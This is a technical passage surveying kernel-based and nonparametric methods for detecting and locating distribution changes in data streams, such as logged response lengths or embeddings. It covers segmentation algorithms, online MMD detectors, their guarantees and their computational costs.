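An alternative is to keep only the order of the values. In *Using Transcripts for Nonparametric Monitoring of Serial Dependence*, Weiß and Amigó (2026) replace each run of three observations with its ordinal pattern, the list of positions from smallest value to largest. Response lengths of 120, 300 and 210 tokens have the pattern (1, 3, 2). If the next response has 90 tokens, the following run is 300, 210, 90, with the pattern (3, 2, 1). A transcript is the rearrangement that turns one pattern into the next. This one has size 2 because it needs only two swaps of neighbours, from (1, 3, 2) to (3, 1, 2) and then to (3, 2, 1).

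If observations are independent and continuous, every ordering of four values is equally likely, so the size of a transcript has mean 11/6 whatever the marginal distribution. The simplest of Weiß and Amigó's charts keeps a weighted average of recent sizes and raises an alarm when that average is too far from 11/6. Its limits can be set without a reference sample. The chart cannot detect a change that leaves the observations independent, so it complements a test of the marginal distribution.

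Weiß and Amigó set the chart's limits to give an average run length (ARL) of 370 observations before an alarm on an independent stream, then simulated series in which each value depends on the previous one. When each new observation had a weight of 5%, which gives the chart a long memory, the ARL fell to 172 at a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring values, 82 at 0.4 and 34 at 0.8. The effect of negative correlation depended on the weight. At a correlation of −0.4, the ARL was 1,539 with a weight of 25%, about four times that of an independent stream, but 93 with a weight of 5%. On 70 yields from a chemical process with a correlation of about −0.59, the 5% chart raised an alarm at observation 23 and the 25% chart never did.

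These charts detect dependence whether or not it has changed. A healthy stream of response lengths with a correlation of 0.4 would set off the 5% chart about every 82 observations. The operator can fit a model of the normal dependence and monitor what remains after subtracting its predictions, but the guarantee then relies on the model.

Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *CHASM*, track the dependence itself in streams of vectors. They start from the model

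$$x_t = \Theta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

in which the matrix $\Theta$ describes how each coordinate depends on the previous values of all the others and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. In two dimensions, let $\Theta$ first shrink each vector by a factor $\theta$ and later also turn it by a right angle. The covariance of a single observation is $(1-\theta^2)^{-1}I$ in both cases, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so with normal noise the marginal distributions are identical. The eigenvalues of $\Theta$, which describe how fast patterns decay and whether they oscillate, change from $\theta, \theta$ to $i\theta, -i\theta$.

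CHASM updates an estimate of $\Theta$ with every observation and can give old data less weight. It computes the estimate's largest eigenvalues and matches each to the nearest one from the previous step, because software returns them in no fixed order. It then monitors a weighted average of the eigenvalues' movements and raises an alarm when the movements add up in a consistent direction.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected; a perfect score is 1. On simulated two-dimensional streams, CHASM scored 0.75 with normal noise and 0.73 with heavy-tailed noise. The nearest competitor, which monitors prediction errors, scored 0.74 and 0.62, and a method that ignores order scored 0.40 and 0.32. On sequences of text embeddings from newsgroup posts, CHASM scored 0.73 against 0.67 for the runner-up, and on those from encyclopedia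 articles, 0.50 against 0.49. On accelerometer data, CHASM scored 0.35 and a competitor scored 0.47.

Each figure is the method's best over a grid of settings, so an operator who must fix the settings in advance should expect worse results. The comparison also omits MMD on lagged pairs. The theorems concern the accuracy of the estimate of $\Theta$ and do not give an ARL for the alarm. Eigenvalues also omit part of the dynamics. If a coordinate with a long memory and one with a short memory swap roles, $\Theta$ changes but its eigenvalues stay the same. A characteristic kernel on lagged pairs would detect the swap, given enough data.

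## Locating changes in a recorded stream

An operator reviewing last month's logs has the whole record available and usually wants to know when the behaviour changed. If refusals rose on the 14th, a deployment on the 13th may be the cause, but one on the 20th cannot be. These dates also matter when choosing a reference sample before monitoring starts, because a sample that spans an unnoticed change mixes two behaviours. Segmentation divides a record into segments within which the distribution stays the same. The boundaries between segments are the estimated change points.

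### The cost of a segment

Kernel segmentation gives each candidate segment a cost, its spread in feature space. For the observations $x_s,\dots,x_e$ the cost is the sum of squared distances between their feature vectors and the average feature vector of the segment. Expanding the squares leaves only kernel values:

$$C(s,e) = \sum_{t=s}^{e} k(x_t,x_t) - \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{i=s}^{e}\sum_{j=s}^{e} k(x_i,x_j).$$

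Cutting a segment into parts of lengths $a$ and $b$ lowers the total cost by

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,\|\hat\mu_{\text{left}}-\hat\mu_{\text{right}}\|^2,$$

where $\hat\mu$ stands for the average feature vector of each part. The squared distance is an estimate of the squared MMD between the two parts, so a good cut is one with a large MMD across it and plenty of data on both sides.

Splitting a segment never raises the total loss, and the total is zero when every observation is its own segment. To prevent such over-splitting, the best segmentation minimises the sum of the segment losses plus a penalty $\beta$ for each change.

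A record of $n$ observations has $2^{n-1}$ possible segmentations, far too many to try. Dynamic programming finds the exact minimum anyway. If the last change comes after observation $s$, then the part up to $s$ must itself have the best possible segmentation. Writing $F(t)$ for the lowest penalised cost of the first $t$ observations, with $F(0)=-\beta$ so that the first segment carries no penalty,

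$$F(t) = \min_{0\le s<t}\{F(s) + C(s+1,t) + \beta\}.$$

Take the six numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, 3, −3, whose spread triples after the fourth while the mean stays at zero. The kernel $k(x,y)=xy+x^2y^2$, with features $(x,x^2)$, keeps the arithmetic short. Let the penalty be 30. For the first four numbers the best choice is no change, and $F(1)$ to $F(4)$ come to 0, 2, 2.7 and 4. For the first five it is a change after the fourth, with $F(5)=34$. The last step compares six options:

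| Last change after observation | $F(s)$ | Cost of the final segment | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −30 | 107.3 | 107.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 97.6 | 127.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 84 | 116 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 61.3 | 94 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 52 |
| 5 | 34 | 0 | 64 |

The penalized cost is lowest with one change, after the fourth number. Before the penalty is added, that cut lowers the cost by 85.3, which is $\frac{4\cdot 2}{6}\times 8^2$, because the average of $x^2$ goes from 1 to 9. With the linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the same cut would not lower the cost. If the penalty is below 18, the procedure also separates 3 from −3, and if it is above 85.3, the procedure reports no change.

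### Choosing the number of changes

Zaid Harchaoui and Olivier Cappé introduced the kernel cost and its dynamic programme in 2007, for records in which the analyst already knows the number of changes. Arlot, Celisse and Harchaoui (2012), in *A Kernel Multiple Change-point Algorithm via Model Selection*, a paper they revised until 2019, removed that requirement. Their procedure first finds the cheapest segmentation into $D$ segments for every $D$ up to a limit $D_{\max}$. It then selects the $D$ with the lowest cost after adding

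$$c_1 \log\binom{n-1}{D-1} + c_2 D.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the segmentations with $D$ segments. For 1,000 observations, there are 999 ways to place one change and about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to place ten. The best-fitting of so many candidates will fit well by chance alone, and the logarithm compensates for that.

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how noisy the data are, so Arlot and colleagues estimate them from the record with the slope heuristic. Once $D$ is well above the true number of segments, further cuts only fit noise, and the minimum cost falls at a steady rate. They regress the minimum cost on the two penalty terms for $D$ between $0.6D_{\max}$ and $D_{\max}$, then multiply the slopes by $-2$ to get the constants. Factors between $-1.7$ and $-2.2$ gave similar results. The regression needs a large $D_{\max}$, and *New efficient algorithms for multiple change-point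 detection with kernels* (Célisse, Marot and colleagues, 2017) suggests 10 to 20 times the expected number of changes. A plain penalty per change, as in the six-number example, is simpler, but it often reported too many changes in the experiments of Arlot and colleagues.

One of those experiments used 500 simulated records of 1,000 independent values with ten changes each. Every segment followed a coin-flip, normal or exponential distribution, all with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. Given the true number of changes, the Gaussian kernel located each change exactly in 38% to 47% of records, and to within a block of six positions in 70% to 79%. A kernel built from five fixed features located each change exactly in 17% to 29% of records, and the linear kernel placed its changes roughly at random. The paper reports results for bandwidths chosen after several were tried, so a first attempt on new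 data may do worse.

### What is proved for independent data

Arlot and colleagues prove an oracle inequality, which compares a procedure's result with the best choice that someone who knew the truth could make. With high probability, the error in the estimated mean embeddings, averaged over the record, is at most twice the lowest value of error plus penalty that any segmentation achieves, plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$. The inequality holds for bounded kernels and any record length. It bounds the error in the embeddings, not in the dates of the changes, and a procedure can satisfy it while missing changes too small to stand out from the noise.

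Garreau and Arlot (2016), in *Consistent change-point detection with kernels*, proved the corresponding result for the dates, using a penalty proportional to the number of segments. If the penalty constant lies in a certain range, then with probability at least $1-e^{-y}$ the procedure finds the right number of segments, $D^*$, and misplaces no change by more than

$$\frac{148\,D^* M^2}{\Delta^2}\,(y+\log n+1)$$

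observations. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest MMD between neighbouring segments and $M^2$ is the upper limit of $k(x,x)$, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. As a fraction of the record, the error therefore shrinks like $\log(n)/n$. With a characteristic kernel this covers every kind of change in the marginal distribution.

The theorem's constants are so large that it can require very long records. Suppose that the standard deviation of a normal score doubles halfway through the record, which gives a squared MMD of 0.094 at bandwidth 1, and that the operator wants 95% confidence. No penalty meets the theorem's conditions until the record has about 314,000 observations, and at that length the theorem guarantees the change's location only to within about 52,000 observations. Garreau and Arlot warn that their constants may be pessimistic and recommend choosing the penalty with the slope heuristic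 instead. In their simulations of changes in the mean, with $n$ between 100 and 1,000 observations, the error as a fraction of the record fell almost exactly like $1/n$, so the number of observations by which a change was misplaced stayed about the same as the record grew.

For kernels that are unbounded on the data, such as the one behind the ordinary energy distance, a weaker theorem requires only finite variance. However, the analyst must know the number of changes and a minimum segment length, and the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly, at roughly $1/\sqrt n$. All of these results assume independent observations. *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2025) extends consistency to streams in which observations more than $m$ steps apart are independent.

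### Computing it on a long stream

A direct implementation stores an $n\times n$ matrix. Célisse and colleagues estimate its size at 80 gigabytes for 100,000 observations, so a million would need 8 terabytes. If the program also computes every segment cost from scratch, its running time grows as $n^4$.

Their exact algorithm avoids both problems by changing the order of the computation. It moves the end point $t$ through the record one observation at a time and keeps only the costs of segments that end at $t$. To move to $t+1$, it computes the kernel value between the new observation and each earlier one, then uses running sums of these values to update all the costs in one pass. The results are identical to those of the direct method, but memory grows like $D_{\max}n$. A record of 100,000 observations takes a few minutes on a laptop. Since the time is quadratic in $n$, a million would take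 several hours.

Pruning discards a candidate position for the last change once it can no longer improve on the others. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced the best-known version, PELT. If $F(s)+C(s+1,t)\ge F(t)$, then a change after $t$ will always be at least as good as one after $s$, and the program can drop $s$ permanently. In the six-number example, candidates 1, 2 and 3 have been dropped by the fifth observation, which leaves three options for the last step instead of six. The running time is close to linear when changes occur regularly throughout the record, because the list of candidates stays short. In a stable stream with two changes in a million observations, the program can discard almost no candidates, so the time remains quadratic.

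Binary segmentation makes the single best cut, then repeats the search within each part. It chooses cuts one at a time and never revisits them, so it can miss a fault that begins and ends within the record. Suppose that observations 101 to 200 out of 300 are faulty and that the squared MMD between faulty and normal behaviour is $\Delta^2$. Cutting at both ends of the fault lowers the unpenalised objective by $66.7\Delta^2$, while the best single cut lowers it by only $16.7\Delta^2$, because it separates normal data from a half-faulty mixture. For any penalty per change between $16.7\Delta^2$ and $33.3\Delta^2$, the exact method finds both changes and binary segmentation stops before finding either.

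Wild binary segmentation searches many random intervals so that some should contain only one change. Seeded binary segmentation uses a fixed set of overlapping intervals instead, which according to *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) is much faster and makes the results easier to reproduce. Searching long intervals with a kernel still takes a lot of computation. Limiting intervals to 10,000 observations makes a million-observation record manageable, but the method may then miss small changes that can only be detected by comparing longer stretches.

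Approximating the kernel itself saves the most computation. Célisse and colleagues select $p$ observations as landmarks and replace every observation with $p$ numbers computed from its kernel values with them. Computing a segment's cost then requires only sums of these vectors, which makes binary segmentation fast. With 100 landmarks, their program took seconds on 100,000 observations. The landmarks have to represent unusual behaviour as well as usual behaviour. If a fault occupies 1% of the record, 100 landmarks drawn at random will all miss it about 37% of the time. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, two different faults far from every landmark would both have features near zero, and the method would miss the boundary between them.

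The table gives orders of magnitude, with 100 as the limit on the number of segments and 100 landmarks.

| Method | Time | Memory | Kernel evaluations for a million observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programme, stored matrix | $D_{\max}n^2$ at best, $D_{\max}n^4$ if naive | $n^2$ | $5\times10^{11}$ |
| Exact algorithm of Célisse and colleagues | $D_{\max}n^2$ | $D_{\max}n$ | $5\times10^{11}$ |
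| Pruning | between $n$ and $n^2$ | $n$ | about $10^9$ with a change every 1,000 observations, up to $5\times10^{11}$ with few changes |
| Binary segmentation, full kernel | $n^2\log D_{\max}$, at worst $D_{\max}n^2$ | $n$ if values are recomputed | $5\times10^{11}$ or more |
| Seeded, intervals up to 10,000 | $10{,}000\,n$ | $n$ | just under $10^{10}$ |
| Landmarks with binary segmentation | $p^2n + pn\log D_{\max}$ | $(D_{\max}+p)n$ | $10^8$ |

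It is less clear how much an exact search improves accuracy. The paper that introduced PELT reported substantial gains over binary segmentation. In a much broader comparison, *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 algorithms on 592 labelled series, many of them from motion sensors and industrial machines. PELT, binary segmentation and a method that merges small segments from the bottom up shared first place with no statistically detectable difference, and no algorithm won on every dataset. Settings mattered more, but Chavelli and colleagues tuned each method on the same labels that they used to score it, which an operator with an unlabelled log cannot do. For such a log, choosing the kernel and the penalty carefully probably helps more than using an exact search. The Python library *ruptures* (2018) lets the user change the kernel or the search with a few parameters.

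### Other measures, other searches

E-divisive, which David Matteson and Nicholas James published in 2014, combines binary segmentation with energy distance, a form of MMD. Its stopping rule distinguishes it from other methods. After each new cut, it shuffles the observations within segments, typically 199 times, and repeats the search on every shuffled copy. It keeps the cut only if the real data give an unusually large value compared with the shuffled copies. It has to repeat the search because, even when nothing has changed, the largest of thousands of values tends to exceed a threshold meant for one date fixed in advance.

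Célisse and colleagues found that E-divisive took about 15 minutes to process 5,000 observations, while their exact algorithm with a Gaussian kernel took 5 seconds. In Arlot and colleagues' simulation with constant mean and variance, E-divisive also detected changes two to five times less often than kernel segmentation did. On autocorrelated streams, it can report too many changes because shuffling the observations destroys the autocorrelation, as McGonigle and Cho's simulations showed.

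For a single numerical measurement, such as response length, empirical distribution functions are a cheaper option. NP-PELT, which Kaylea Haynes, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley published in 2017, builds on a cost by Changliang Zou and colleagues. At a threshold $z$, let $\hat p$ be the share of a segment's $L$ observations at or below $z$. The cost at that threshold is

$$-L\,[\hat p\log\hat p + (1-\hat p)\log(1-\hat p)],$$

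and the method adds this up over $M$ thresholds and minimises the penalised total with PELT. In the six-number example, the shares at or below −2, 0 and 2 go from 0, ½ and 1 to ½, ½ and ½, so two of the three thresholds register the change. Running counts give the cost of any segment in $M$ operations however long it is, with no kernel evaluations and $Mn$ stored counts. The time is about $Mn$ when pruning works and $Mn^2$ when it does not.

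With enough thresholds, this method detects any change in the marginal distribution of one measurement, but it does not extend naturally to embeddings. Summing over thresholds also favours broad changes. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026), which describes software for the online version of the problem, recommends the sum for shifts in location or scale and the maximum over thresholds for changes confined to a tail.

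Graph-based tests work on any data with a distance between observations, including embeddings. They link each observation to its nearest neighbours and count the links that cross a candidate date. Few crossing links suggest a change. When the spread of the data grows, the number of crossing links can stay normal, so newer versions count the links within each side separately. Scanning all dates takes time proportional to the number of links, but building an exact graph for a million observations can require computing all $5\times10^{11}$ pairwise distances. Observations with very many neighbours can also make the estimated date less precise. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, compared two scores from the same graph in simulations and found that they had similar power but estimated different locations.

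The analyst can also measure difference by training a classifier to tell observations before a candidate date from those after it. Performance better than chance is evidence of a change. This method can detect any difference the classifier can learn, including interactions among many features. The analyst must refit the classifier for every candidate date and every shuffled copy, unless it is trained once on separate data. Song warns that on short stretches a classifier may miss weak interactions or exaggerate the separation.

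### How precisely a date is known

All of these methods return a single date for each change. An operator deciding between two deployments an hour apart needs a range. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) constructs a range that contains the true date with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for any record length and any pair of distributions. The method, CONCH, assumes that the record has exactly one change, that the two sides are independent of each other, and that the observations on each side are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent observations from one distribution are exchangeable.

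The method tests every candidate change date $t$. If $t$ is the true date, shuffling the observations before it among themselves, and those after it among themselves, produces a record just as likely as the real one. The score $S_t$ is high when $t$ looks like a plausible date. The p-value $p_t$ is the share of these shuffles whose score is no higher than that of the real record, and the confidence set contains every $t$ with $p_t>\alpha$.

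Suppose $t$ is three observations too early, with 50 observations after it. The first three of those 50 still show the old behaviour. A shuffle of the 50 puts those three first with probability 1 in 19,600, so the real order is extremely unusual among the shuffles, and a score sensitive to that order will exclude $t$.

Coverage holds for any score, but a poor score gives a useless confidence set. For example, the MMD between everything before $t$ and everything after it doesn't change when the data are shuffled within each side, so every $p_t$ equals 1 and no date is excluded. The score has to compare $t$ with other dates. One choice is minus the distance between $t$ and the date that kernel segmentation selects, with the segmentation rerun for each shuffle. Hore and Ramdas prove that every confidence set with this kind of distribution-free guarantee is a case of their construction, and they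 use this to turn any point estimate into a valid set.

Trying all shuffles is impossible for long records, but a random sample of them preserves the guarantee if the real record counts as one more shuffle. With 1,000 observations and 199 shuffles per date, this still takes about 199,000 score computations. A faster variant learns the score from every second observation and tests dates on the rest, which makes the set of dates coarser.

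The method assumes exactly one change. If nothing changed, the confidence set still contains, on average, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of all dates, so a very wide set is a warning that there may be no change to locate. If there were several changes, an operator might apply the method to a window around one of them. But if the operator chose the window by segmenting the same data, the observations inside it are no longer exchangeable given that choice, and the stated coverage may fail. Autocorrelation also breaks exchangeability, because shuffling scatters clumps that occur in the real record. A valid set for an autocorrelated stream needs a version of the method designed for dependent data.

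## Raising an alarm as observations arrive

An online detector must do little work per observation and keep only a summary of the past, whereas a segmentation method can return to the whole record. The detectors below respond to changes in the whole distribution, most of them by using the MMD. They differ in what they store, what they compare with recent observations, and how many observations they treat as recent.

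### A fixed window: the Scan B-statistic

Shuang Li, Yao Xie, Hanjun Dai and Le Song published the Scan B-statistic in 2019. Wei and Xie (2022), in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, whose journal version appeared in 2026, describe its online form and then extend it. The operator draws $N$ blocks of $B$ observations at random from the reference sample. After each new observation, the detector takes the latest $B$ observations and estimates the squared MMD between them and each reference block. It averages the $N$ estimates and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_B$ that this average has when nothing has changed:

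$$Z_B(t) = \frac{1}{N\sigma_B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2\big(\text{block}_i,\ \text{latest } B\big).$$

It raises an alarm when $Z_B(t)$ exceeds a threshold $b$. The reference sample supplies $\sigma_B$ before monitoring begins.

Using more reference blocks reduces the noise they contribute, but every comparison shares the same recent window, so that window's noise remains. The variance of the average is proportional to $(N+3)/N$, where $N$ is the number of blocks. Going from 1 block to 15 cuts the standard deviation by 45%, and an unlimited number would cut it by only another 9%. In Wei and Xie's simulations, performance was stable from 15 blocks upward.

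The window length $B$ is harder to choose, because the best length depends on the size of the change, which the operator does not know in advance. Suppose the standard deviation of a normally distributed score doubles, with a kernel bandwidth of 1 and 15 blocks. Once the window contains only changed observations, $Z_B$ averages about $0.22B$. While only the last $k$ have changed, the squared MMD is smaller by a factor $(k/B)^2$, and $Z_B$ averages $0.22k^2/B$. With a threshold of 10, a window of 25 will usually miss the change, because the average levels off at 5.6. The average reaches the threshold after about 47 observations with a window of 50, 67 with a window of 100, and 94 with a window of 200. The best length for this change is about 45, because a shorter window is too noisy and a longer one dilutes the change with old data.

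### Trying every window: the online kernel CUSUM

Wei and Xie compute $Z_B$ for every window length from 2 to a maximum $w$ and monitor the largest value. Page's CUSUM similarly maximizes a likelihood ratio over possible starting times for the change. In the example, the largest value reaches 10 after about 45 observations for any $w$ of at least 45, but the threshold should be somewhat higher because checking more windows creates more chances of a false alarm. Nested windows share kernel values, so the search takes at most a constant factor more computation than summing all the kernel values for the longest window.

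Their approximation to the average delay is

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{b}{\rho\,\mathrm{MMD}^2},$$

where $\rho$ converts the squared MMD into units of noise; in the example $\rho\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.22. A threshold of order $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$ is enough, so the delay has the form of the delay law, with the squared MMD in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wei and Xie also prove that a maximum window of order $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$ loses almost nothing against unlimited memory. The constant, however, depends on the unknown change, and their delay formula requires $w$ to be at least seven times the delay. In simulations, the detector typically failed to raise an alarm in reasonable time if the change needed more than $w$ observations. The maximum window thus limits how small a change the operator can find.

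KCUSUM is a related method that needs less computation. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (Saravanan, Siehien and colleagues, 2024) tested it on scientific simulations. KCUSUM takes new observations two at a time, estimates the squared MMD from that pair and a pair of reference observations, subtracts a constant $\delta$, and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. Each step needs only four kernel values. Estimates from so few observations are very noisy, and the total still tends to fall after a change whose squared MMD is below $\delta$.

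### Turning a kernel into a few random cosines

A running average of feature vectors would remove the need to store old observations. The Gaussian kernel's feature vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed in 2007 how to replace them with short ones, called random Fourier features.

The Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference $x-y$. By a theorem of Salomon Bochner, any continuous kernel of this kind with $k(x,x)=1$ is an average of cosines,

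$$k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\cos(\omega^\top(x-y))\big],$$

over a random frequency $\omega$. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\nu$, each coordinate of $\omega$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\nu$. The identity $\cos(a-b) = \cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b$ then separates $x$ from $y$. The operator draws $r$ frequencies once and maps every observation to the vector

$$z(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\big(\cos\omega_1^\top x,\ \sin\omega_1^\top x,\ \dots,\ \cos\omega_r^\top x,\ \sin\omega_r^\top x\big).$$

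The inner product $\langle z(x), z(y)\rangle$ is the average of $\cos(\omega_j^\top(x-y))$ over the $r$ frequencies, which approximates $k(x,y)$.

For $x=0$, $y=1$ and bandwidth 1, the exact kernel value $k$ is 0.607. The four frequencies 0.4, −1.3, 0.9 and 0.2 give cosines of 0.921, 0.267, 0.622 and 0.980, which average 0.698. The standard error of an average over $r$ frequencies is $(1-k^2)/\sqrt{2r}$, or 0.22 with four frequencies and 0.014 with a thousand.

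The MMD between two samples becomes the ordinary distance between two average vectors with $2r$ coordinates. The detector updates an average by adding one vector to a sum, however many observations came before. With 768-coordinate embeddings and 500 frequencies, computing the features still takes 384,000 multiplications per observation, and storing the frequencies takes about 3 megabytes.

The approximation also loses some accuracy. The squared distance between the averages estimates the mean of $|\phi_P(\omega_j)-\phi_Q(\omega_j)|^2$ over the chosen frequencies, where $\phi_P$ and $\phi_Q$ are the characteristic functions of the two distributions. For the doubled standard deviation, whose exact squared MMD is 0.094, the choice of frequencies typically moves this mean by 27% with 10 frequencies and by 4% with 500. A finite set of frequencies is also never characteristic, because the characteristic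 functions of two different distributions can agree at all of them. Drawing the frequencies at random makes that unlikely for any particular change.

### A doubling grid of windows

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, use these features in a detector that needs neither a reference sample nor a window length. After $n$ observations, it compares the last $2^j$ with everything before them, for $j = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and raises an alarm if

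$$\sqrt{\frac{2^j(n-2^j)}{n}}\;\big\|\bar z_{\text{before}} - \bar z_{\text{last } 2^j}\big\| > \lambda_n$$

for any of them. The factor in front puts the noise of all the comparisons on the same scale. At the millionth observation, the grid has 19 window lengths, where a full search would have almost a million.

The grid loses little sensitivity. Suppose the change began $k$ observations ago, where $k$ lies between two powers of two. The shorter window contains only changed observations but omits some of them, while the longer one includes them all along with some data from before the change. In the worst case, when $k$ is $\sqrt2$ times the shorter length, the better of the two windows retains 71% of the squared signal that a window of exactly $k$ would have. With a long history, the grid therefore lengthens the delay by at most about 41%.

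The theorems apply to the exact grid, which the published algorithm only approximates. The algorithm stores sums of feature vectors in blocks and merges neighbouring blocks of equal size, much as a binary counter carries digits. This keeps memory logarithmic but makes the available window lengths vary. At observation 1,025 they are exact powers of two, but one step later, after a round of merging, every possible split leaves a single observation on one side.

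Because the reference is the whole past, the squared signal can't exceed $\eta\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$ if the change comes after $\eta$ observations, however long monitoring continues. The delay theorem therefore requires a long enough history. It also requires bounded data and a number of frequencies that grows with the inverse fourth power of the MMD, so a change with half the MMD needs sixteen times as many. Under these conditions, the delay is at most a constant times $\log(2\eta/\alpha)/\mathrm{MMD}^2$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ also limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun prove that no detector with that false-alarm limit can have a worst-case delay of smaller order than $\log(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The two bounds differ only by logarithmic terms and unspecified constants.

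MMD on exponential windows (MMDEW) applies a similar idea to the kernel itself. Florian Kalinke, Marco Heyden and colleagues published it in 2025. It summarises the past in windows whose lengths grow exponentially with age and computes the MMD across their boundaries. Its memory use grows like $\log n$, and its time per observation grows like a power of $\log n$.

### Moving averages instead of windows

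NEWMA, which Nicolas Keriven, Damien Garreau and Iacopo Poli published in 2020, stores two exponentially weighted averages of the feature vectors. One average discounts old observations faster than the other, and NEWMA raises an alarm when the distance between the two is too large. It doesn't need to store observations or have a reference sample, but Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun point out that choosing its two forgetting rates amounts to choosing two window lengths.

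Suppose the fast average gives each new observation a weight of 10% and the slow one a weight of 2%. After a change, the fast average moves faster than the slow one, and the expected gap between them peaks at 55% of the MMD after 19 observations. By the hundredth observation, the gap has fallen to 13% because both averages now reflect the new behaviour. A change that NEWMA misses in the first few dozen observations after it occurs will probably stay undetected.

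Jiang and Bodenham let the data set the forgetting rate. Their detector, OKAFF, keeps one weighted sum of feature vectors and its total weight,

$$M_t = \lambda_{t-1}M_{t-1} + z(x_t), \qquad W_t = \lambda_{t-1}W_{t-1} + 1,$$

and monitors $S_t = \|M_t/W_t\|^2$. A forgetting factor $\lambda$ of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 observations, and one of 0.9 a memory of about ten. At each step, the detector measures the squared distance between the new feature vector and the previous average, and moves $\lambda$ a small step in the direction that would have reduced it. In their example, $\lambda$ stayed close to 1 before the change, dropped soon after it and then recovered.

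OKAFF raises an alarm when $S_t$ leaves a band around its normal value. $S_t$ is the average similarity between two observations drawn from the weighted past, so it measures how spread out the stream is, not how far it has moved. If the standard deviation of a normal score doubles, $S_t$ falls from about 0.58 to 0.33 at bandwidth 1 and stays there. If instead the mean rises by one standard deviation, the new observations are as similar to each other as the old ones were, so $S_t$ dips only while the weighted past contains both old and new observations. It falls by at most a quarter of the squared MMD, here from 0.58 to 0.53, and then returns to normal. With a characteristic kernel, the mean embedding can identify changes of any kind. Jiang and Bodenham argue that $S_t$ can too, but it keeps only the embedding's length. Their simulations show that OKAFF still detects large shifts quickly,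 during the dip.

### Counting observations in fitted bins

*Kernel QuantTree* (Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023) fits a histogram to the reference sample instead of averaging features. The algorithm picks one reference observation as a centre and draws a ball around it that contains a set share of the sample, such as one in 32. It removes those observations and repeats the step on the rest. Whatever lies outside all the balls forms the last bin. The algorithm chooses centres that make the resulting groups as compact as possible, and the distance can account for correlations between coordinates.

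The original method tests data in batches. Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues (2024), in *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams*, turn it into an online detector, KQT-EWMA, with a moving average for each bin:

$$Z_{j,t} = 0.95\,Z_{j,t-1} + 0.05\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in \text{bin } j], \qquad T_t = \sum_{j=1}^{32}\frac{(Z_{j,t}-\hat\pi_j)^2}{\hat\pi_j}.$$

Here $\hat\pi_j$ is the expected share of observations in bin $j$. A large $T_t$ means that recent observations fall into the bins in unusual proportions.

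Each ball ends at a reference observation, so the share of future observations that fall inside it depends only on ranks, not on the shape of the data. The true shares of the bins jointly follow a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the sample size and the target shares. An operator can therefore simulate the detector and set its thresholds before seeing any data. Nogara Notarianni and colleagues choose a threshold for each time step so that the chance of a false alarm, given none so far, is always $1/\mathrm{ARL}$, which makes the run length geometric.

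The guarantee is an average over possible reference samples, but an operator has only one. With 32 bins and 128 reference observations, the true share of a bin typically differs from its target by about 50% of the target, compared with about 9% for 4,096 observations.

### What each detector costs

In the table, $N$ is the number of reference blocks, $B$ the window length, $w$ the maximum window, $r$ the number of frequencies, $n$ the number of observations so far, $K$ the number of bins and $d$ the number of coordinates. Entries omit constant factors and, except in the last row, treat $d$ as fixed. Every method also needs a threshold, and all but KQT-EWMA need a kernel bandwidth.

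| Detector | Time per observation | Memory | Reference sample | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan B | $NB$ with running sums, $NB^2$ without | $NB$ | yes | $B$, $N$ |
| Online kernel CUSUM | $Nw^2$ | $Nw$ | yes | $w$, $N$ |
| NEWMA | $r$ | $r$ | no | two forgetting rates, $r$ |
| MMDEW | a power of $\log n$ | $\log n$ | no | none beyond kernel and threshold |
| Random-feature grid | $r\log n$ | $r\log n$ | no | $r$ |
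| OKAFF | $r$ | $r$ | only to set the threshold | starting value, limits and step size for $\lambda$, $r$ |
| KQT-EWMA | $Kd$ with plain distances, $Kd^2$ or more with correlations | $Kd$, plus $d^2$ with correlations | yes | $K$, averaging weight, type of distance |

Even the methods without a reference sample usually need some normal data to set the bandwidth. They are also less sensitive to slow drift, because gradual changes become part of their baseline.

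### Setting the threshold

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun derive a threshold from theory alone. If nothing has changed and the observations are independent, one scaled comparison exceeds $\sqrt2 + s$ with probability at most $e^{-s^2/2}$. The first $2\gamma$ observations involve at most $2\gamma\log_2(2\gamma)$ comparisons. The threshold

$$\lambda = \sqrt2 + \sqrt{2\log\big(4\gamma\log_2(2\gamma)\big)}$$

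makes the probability of each so small that, even added together, they come to at most one half. The detector then survives the first $2\gamma$ observations at least half the time, so its ARL is at least $\gamma$. The argument needs no knowledge of the normal distribution and holds for any number of frequencies.

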